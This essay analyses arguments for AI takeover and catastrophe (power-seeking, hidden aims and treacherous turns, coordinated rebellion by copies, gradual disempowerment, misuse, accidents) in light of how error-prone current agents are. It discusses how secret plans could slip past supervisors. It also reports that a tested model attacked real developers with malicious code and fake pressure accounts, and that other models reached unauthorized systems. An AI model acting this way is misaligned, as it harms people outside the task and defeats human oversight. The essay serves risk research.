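In *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares explain that models make up facts because they learn to imitate text. A real legal brief cites real cases, so a brief with invented cases resembles it more closely than one that admits the writer does not know the law. They accept that hallucination limits current AI, because a project like building a moon rocket takes long chains of reasoning with very few errors. But they do not know whether the problem will hold AI back for years or is the last obstacle before a critical threshold. The money at stake could mean somebody will solve it soon, or the problem's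 survival despite that money could mean it is unusually hard. They think the answer matters little, because more reliable AI will come eventually, from improved language models or a new design.

Their caution about timing was sensible, because the best models have since become much better at factual recall. But an argument is difficult to test if it holds whether hallucination is easy or hard to fix, and whether progress is fast or slow. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques of the book, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

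*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* takes the objection further. It argues that the classic warnings concern machines that model the world and pursue goals as people do, but with inhuman values and far more processing power, and that language models may belong to a different class. If so, the limits of language models need not apply to a true general intelligence, just as studying the hand-written opponents in a video game from 2000 wouldn't show how a language model works.

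The essay accepts that language models are basically safe, even at 1,000 times their size, but argues that the properties that make them safe also keep them from doing anything revolutionary. Companies want revolutionary AI, so they will look for a way to remove the limit. Someone may make a seemingly small change to the design and keep assuming the system is safe, even though the change has removed the reason to think so.

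The essay predicted in 2023 that language models would not make outstanding discoveries on their own, but in 2026 large teams of language-model agents proved major results in mathematics, some with little human help. The limit may never have existed, or reinforcement learning and tools may have removed it. Either way, the essay's own reasoning implies that the assurance of safety is gone too. Current agents also therefore provide more relevant data than the title suggests. The author conceded in the comments that the title might not be the most accurate and restated the main point more modestly, saying that the calculations in current models may lack something essential to general intelligence, so it is risky to assume that future machines will share their limits.

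That modest version is right, but using it to defend a takeover argument makes the argument's date harder to support. Many people expect dangerous AI soon because neural networks are improving so quickly. If the dangerous machine is a neural network, it will have a network's weaknesses unless something has removed them. If it is instead a new design that calculates exactly and rewrites itself at will, the trend in neural networks is not evidence of when it will arrive, just as nobody could have predicted the year of the first jet from the rising speed of propeller planes. To use the trend to date the new design, the argument must show that neural networks will lead to it.

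Somebody might be able to show this. Neural network agents already write much of the code for AI research, and they could help discover a better design. The argument would then need an estimate of how long that would take. Yudkowsky and Soares mention one precedent, the design behind modern chatbots, which dates from 2017 and matured in 2022. Those five years are a single data point, and AI researchers might be faster next time. Likewise, someone who expects AI to remain safe for decades because networks make mistakes has to explain why nobody will reduce the mistakes or replace the networks.

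### Which limits are likely to last

How well a current limit predicts the limits of future machines depends on its cause. Some limits arise because networks learn by adjusting weights until their answers are approximately right. These limits can shrink, but more training alone is not guaranteed to remove them. Tools have already removed other limits, and some are shrinking from one model to the next.

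| Limit | Status | Effect on the two arguments |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee of a correct answer for every input | Follows from learning by approximation | A secret plan cannot count on zero slips |
| The weights hold only part of the training text | Follows from learning by approximation | The agent must look up many details and may leave traces |
| New training can damage old abilities | Follows from learning by approximation, though better methods reduce it | Slows an agent that edits itself, but not one that trains a successor |
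| Errors in long calculations and formal proofs | Removed by tools, if the agent uses them | Offers no protection against technical steps such as writing code to break into a computer |
| Loss of the context after a session | Largely removed by files | Makes long plans possible, but in a form that people can read |
| Made-up facts, mistakes per step and confusion in long texts | Shrinking | Makes secret plans less likely to fail each year |
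| Poor choice of research ideas | Possibly shrinking | Keeps people involved in building successors for now |

The longest-lasting obstacles to rapid self-improvement are outside the network. Even an agent with perfect recall and flawless arithmetic would have to wait for chips, experiments and training runs. This weakens the argument for rapid self-improvement, and eliminating hallucinations would not change that. A new design that needed little training could restore the argument, but nobody has shown that such a design is close. The version in which improvement takes months at several companies survives, but it must also assume that people fail to respond in time.

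The treacherous turn argument requires only that an agent slip too rarely for its supervisors to catch it. It does not depend on the claim that a current agent could carry out a long secret plan without a single slip, which is close to refuted. Agents are becoming more reliable, so their errors only delay the argument for plans that require years of deception. The length of the delay depends on whether supervision improves faster than the agents do. Nothing known about machine error weakens or delays the version in which a system behaves well until a better option appears.

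## Risk arguments that need only capable and fallible agents

Human conspirators forget things and miscalculate, yet some still seize power. Several arguments about AI risk don't require machines to be any less fallible. We can test such an argument by assuming machines lack perfect recall, exact computation, easy self-upgrading and easy copying, then checking whether any of its premises fails.

### Systems that plan and seek power

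One of the most detailed arguments of this kind has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put them roughly as follows, with 2070 as the deadline:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
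3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

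A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans. It has strategic awareness if that model can predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if the system got more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans ahead but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board.

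Such systems might seek power because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

The classic machine advantages appear in the background to this argument. A footnote repeats Bostrom's comparison of neurons with processors and mentions memory, reliable components, editing and duplication. These advantages explain why machines could one day far exceed human ability, but none is a premise of the argument. Carlsmith says explicitly that the systems need not be able to modify themselves or learn while in use, and he puts less weight on rapid self-improvement than earlier writers did. The model for agentic planning is a person who arranges a trip from New York to San Francisco, and someone who forgets a passport or misses a flight still counts as a planner.

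So the argument doesn't require perfect recall, exact computation or self-upgrading. It doesn't strictly require easy copying either, though easy copying makes the fourth and fifth premises more likely to be true, because they concern the total effect of all such systems.

Fallibility strengthens the premise that safe systems are hard to build. To be safe in the required sense, a system must avoid unintended power-seeking on every input it meets. A model that seeks power on only one input in ten million would still do so about 100 times a day if it received a billion requests a day. A network that learned its behaviour by approximation is not guaranteed to avoid such rare failures.

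Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. In the 2021 estimate, the first premise, that people could build such systems by 2070, had a chance of about 65%. The other five premises together therefore had a chance of about 8%, the same as five premises at 60% each. If AI progress had since made the first premise certain and changed nothing else, the estimate would have risen only from 5% to 8%. Most of the doubt concerns the systems' aims and how people would respond, and neither depends much on how well a network remembers or calculates.

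### Enough copies to outnumber people

Karnofsky's argument from numbers does not require systems that outperform the best humans at anything. It has four main premises:

1. AI systems become about as good as skilled people at any work that people can do remotely from a computer.
2. People run them in numbers that rival the human population, and give them access to money, machines and perhaps weapons.
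3. Most of these systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it.
4. People fail to shut down enough of them in time.

Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that the machines would be hostile and asked only whether they would win. He compared them to a huge group of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. Such people would forget things and make mistakes but would still be a serious threat.

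However, the argument fails without cheap copying. At GPT-5's prices, running one instance continuously would cost $16,000 a year, so 300 million copies would cost $4.8 trillion a year. If each copy cost $100,000 a year, the total would be $30 trillion, or roughly a quarter of the world's annual output, and nobody would run that many. The copies also need hardware that people let them use, at least at first.

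Errors matter most if the copies have to judge when to rebel. Karnofsky compared them to rebels in a civil war, who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks until they see a chance to win together. If 1% of 300 million copies misjudged the timing, three million would rebel early. Karnofsky expected some scattered incidents that would not make the world stop using AI, but three million early rebellions would be hard to overlook. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so in practice either nearly all of them or very few might rebel too early.

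One objection is that AI systems from rival companies would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replied that this doesn't help if the systems side with each other against people, because their total number and resources then matter most. He is right, but his reply makes the argument depend even more on the systems having a common aim. Easy copying can supply the numbers, but nobody has shown that current models share an aim across different jobs.

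### The same plans without perfect memory

José Luis Ricón's *Set Sail For Fail?*, published on his blog Nintil, examines how dangerous a machine could be without overnight nanotechnology, the ability to talk anyone into anything, or more than modest self-improvement. Many people dismiss takeover stories because they involve the first two. The imagined machine descends from language models and is no more persuasive than the most skilled human con artist. Its goal is assumed to be making Earth uninhabitable, because the essay is about whether such a machine could win, whatever its reasons for trying.

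Ricón kept speed, superior planning and memory as the machine's advantages. The machine starts out knowing all public data and perfectly remembers anything it learns later. Ricón compares it to a version of Google whose staff communicate by telepathy, remember as much as they like and think 100 times faster than normal. Ricón argues that such a company could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time.

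Neural network agents don't have that memory, so the essay's scenarios need to be checked without assuming it. In one, the machine breaks into a shop's customer records and immediately recognizes the name of somebody in the US nuclear chain of command, which an ordinary hacker would probably miss. A neural network would have to recall this obscure fact from its weights, which is what networks do worst. It could look up every customer instead. At 1,000 tokens per name and $10 per million tokens, a million names would cost $10,000. But the agent would have to suspect that the list was worth checking, and a million searches would leave a trail.

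In another scenario, the machine uses a stolen identity to found a robotics company, hires a person to represent it, and invents colleagues for the real employees to chat with. The machine might have to keep its lies consistent for years. It would rely mostly on files to do this, as human fraudsters do. An agent that forgot to check its notes might give an invented colleague two different home towns. Employees would probably dismiss one mistake as a joke or a typing error, but those who noticed several might become suspicious.

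Errors are a bigger problem than forgetting for a plan to attack many important people at once. If each of 50 attacks has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all 50 succeed is about 0.5%. At 99% each, it is about 60%. The machine cannot rehearse on the real targets, and any survivors would know that something was wrong.

The scenarios therefore still work without perfect memory, but they become slower and riskier. Notes and searches can replace most of what the machine would have remembered. Time is a greater obstacle. Ricón thinks that without nanotechnology the machine would need either human helpers or many robots, and doubts that anyone could develop good robots without trial and error and on-site experts. The longer the plan takes, the more chances there are for a bad note or a suspicious employee to ruin it.

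### Decisions that people hand over

People could also lose control without any AI system planning to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument in six claims:

1. The economy, governments and culture serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
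3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system make the others worse, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or influence what happens.

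Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee to earn money, and customers can pay for it mainly because they work too. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want unless governments redistributed income. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

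Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In one, people stay comfortable, or even get richer, while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In the other, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can no longer afford necessities.

This argument relies on cheap copying. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. The argument also involves quick retraining, but companies can do that, so the agents don't need to upgrade themselves. The agents have to be good enough, at their price, for people to hand them decisions, which doesn't require perfect recall or exact computation.

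How good that is depends on the price of a mistake. Suppose an insurance clerk costs $60 per claim and gets 2% of claims wrong, while an AI system costs $2 and gets 5% wrong. If a mistake costs the insurer $400, the clerk costs $68 per claim in total and the AI system $22, so the insurer saves money with a system that makes more than twice as many mistakes. If a mistake costs $5,000, the clerk is the better choice, at $160 against $252. In general, a company saves money by switching if:

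saving per decision > extra error rate × cost of an error to the company

In this example, switching pays as long as a mistake costs less than about $1,900. Errors therefore delay the handover of decisions where mistakes are expensive, such as approving a new drug, more than that of routine decisions. But the formula includes only costs to the company. If a customer bears the cost of a wrongly refused claim, the insurer may switch even though society loses.

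AI errors also protect people's influence to some extent, because people have to catch and fix them. Google DeepMind's staff, for example, still had to help with most code changes in late 2026, and workers who are needed can bargain or strike. But only a few thousand specialists may have this influence, and it shrinks as the systems improve.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like those in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. This may be unrealistic, because if the economy and governments stopped working properly, companies might be unable to build chips and data centres, and the process could stall. The objection applies less to the outcome in which the economy thrives while people lose influence than to the one in which people go hungry.

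The loss also might not be permanent, since voters could demand taxes on AI profits or reserve some decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that companies or countries that held back would fall behind the rest. Such pressure seems plausible for companies in a competitive market, but less so for courts and parliaments, which can't lose customers to a cheaper rival.

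### Misuse

An AI system that succeeds at an attack once in 20 tries is still useful to a criminal if each try takes little money or effort and nobody traces the failures. Misuse therefore requires only a system that can sometimes do harm and a person with access who wants to cause that harm. Because that person supplies the aim, this risk doesn't depend on whether AI would seek power.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

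Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at $429 and 42.6 hours. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but a much lower rate would be enough for an attacker. At $168 per attempt, even a 5% success rate would mean an average cost of about $3,400 per success.

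The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show that a criminal could do the same with the public version.

The models made errors and still succeeded. Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. With nobody watching, they lost only some time and money when an experiment failed. A security team might have noticed some of the failures, but the test does not show how often.

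### Accidents

A system can cause harm that nobody intended if it sometimes acts outside its instructions, has access to something that matters, and is not stopped in time. None of the four machine advantages is necessary for this, though more copies mean more accidents.

In July 2026 AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused the code, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted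 real developers in UK cyber test* reports, and AISI found no resulting harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model attacked at most partly because it honestly mistook everyone it met for part of the simulation. In simulated replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

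Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which people made the first mistake. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, so such accidents seem to be rare.

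Accidents like these fall far short of a takeover. Carlsmith argues that a system that doesn't seek power is limited by the power it already has and won't resist being stopped. An accident could become a catastrophe only if people had first put a fallible system in charge of something very important. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people might come to do that.

### Expert hackers that fall short as employees

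GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardened network every time, but in November it was among the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average on Epoch AI's tasks, which included graphic design and planning research projects.

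Differences between the tasks help reconcile the two findings. A hacker who gets into a system knows it at once and can keep trying until something works, but an agent has no comparable way to tell whether a research plan is sensible or a chart will make sense to readers. Epoch AI's tasks also require models to gather context for themselves, as its staff do.

Karnofsky's argument from numbers is about future systems, because his hundreds of millions of copies have to match skilled people at all remote work, and the best models of late 2026 don't. Adding copies doesn't help much if they all fail at the same things. Carlsmith's argument requires systems to outperform people only at some tasks that bring power, and he lists hacking as one of them. But the AISI test had no human competitors, so it doesn't show that the models outperform the best human hackers. Carlsmith also expects a system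 with advanced capability to automate a task almost fully, which is a higher standard than doing well in a test.

Gradual disempowerment requires the least ability from agents. A company may use a system that scores 65% if one employee can correct its work faster than three could do it from scratch. Misuse is possible even if the model falls short of an employee's standard, because a criminal who wants to break into a network doesn't need a model that can plan a research project.

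A takeover would also involve a lot of work that is more like Epoch AI's than like hacking, such as winning over human allies, running businesses and deciding which of several vague opportunities to pursue. Current agents are weakest at this kind of work, which for now limits what even an agent with superb hacking skills could do with its access.

### Errors that give warning and errors that do harm

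The July incident led to changes because the agent made a visible mistake. According to iTnews, AISI scanned about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour and began to build real-time monitoring and finer network controls into future tests. Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

But people may take a long time to notice a warning. The earliest of Anthropic's four cases happened in January 2026. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts in July missed it, and the company found it only in August. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a model's invalid justifications can make monitoring harder, because readers may conclude that the model was confused when the real problem was what it was willing to do. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think it was in a simulation.

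Errors give people more warning about a system's routine uses than about the rare decisions where a failure would be worst, because frequent use exposes more failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses will fail about ten times a week if people use it 10,000 times a week, and they will soon know its weaknesses. If a government uses the same model once a year, in a crisis, it has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a failure, so the model's record will probably look perfect even though it is no safer.

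Better reliability doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per task and people use it for ten times as many tasks, the total number of mistakes stays the same. The mistakes may also be more serious, because people trust a more reliable model with more important work.

On balance, agents' fallibility makes plans that require secrecy less worrying, since a single mistake can expose the plan to people who would stop it. It offers no such reassurance about accidents, because there the mistake itself does the harm. It mainly affects how fast gradual disempowerment happens.

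### Whether institutions can adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will have time to adjust to AI. They compared it to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganize production around it. They expected companies to try AI systems on low-stakes work before trusting them with anything critical. They also wanted policy to build resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly. For example, they preferred to counter fraudulent emails with filters that work no matter who or what wrote the message, rather than with restrictions on the model.

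Ricón also favours resilience, because what a hostile AI can do depends on its surroundings. An AI running in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could achieve nothing, however intelligent it was. Ivan Vendrov, who reviewed the essay, objected that this was like responding to the risks of self-driving cars by building taller highway barriers. Ricón accepted that making one system safe should take fewer resources than protecting a whole society from it, but replied that bad actors might use unsafe systems anyway. The reply is strongest for misuse, since nobody can make every model in the world safe.

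Some evidence from 2026 supports the view that institutions can cope. Epoch AI data linked in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) indicated that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5, although the release was only a few months earlier. AISI changed its tests within months of its own incident.

The pace of improvement is the main reason for doubt. Constantin reports that AISI's hardest network took five months to design, build and secure, and the first models to beat it did so on their first attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold for much longer. A model had first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. A hospital that replaces its computers every ten years can't keep up with that pace, although it may be able to buy protection from a company that uses the same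 models for defence.

Adaptation works best against misuse and accidents, because they happen repeatedly and people can learn from each case. It offers less protection against the rebellion Karnofsky describes, which might come after few failures to learn from. It is least convincing as an answer to gradual disempowerment, since the institutions that would have to adapt are the ones that Kulveit and colleagues expect to stop depending on people. Slow change gives a parliament time to act, but companies can use the same time to gain influence over it.

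The table compares these arguments with the two that need a fast-improving or nearly error-free machine. "Needed" means the argument fails without the advantage, and "helps" means the advantage makes the outcome more likely.

| Argument | Perfect recall | Exact computation | Easy self-upgrading | Cheap copying | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by one system | Helps | Helps | Needed | Helps | A lead that rivals can't close in time |
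| Years of hidden aims | Helps | Needed, in the form of very few slips | No | Makes secrecy harder | An aim that survives until the system can win |
| Power-seeking, as in Carlsmith | No | No | No | Helps | Unintended power-seeking that people fail to correct |
| Karnofsky's argument from numbers | No | No | No | Needed | A common hostile aim, and hardware that people leave running |
| Scenarios in Ricón's essay | Assumed, but notes and searches replace most of it | Helps | No | Helps | A harmful goal, and human helpers or robots |
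| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No | Needed | Institutions that fail to preserve human influence |
| Misuse | No | No | No | Helps | A person with access and a harmful aim |
| Accidents | No | No | No | Adds to the number | Access to something important, and too little supervision |
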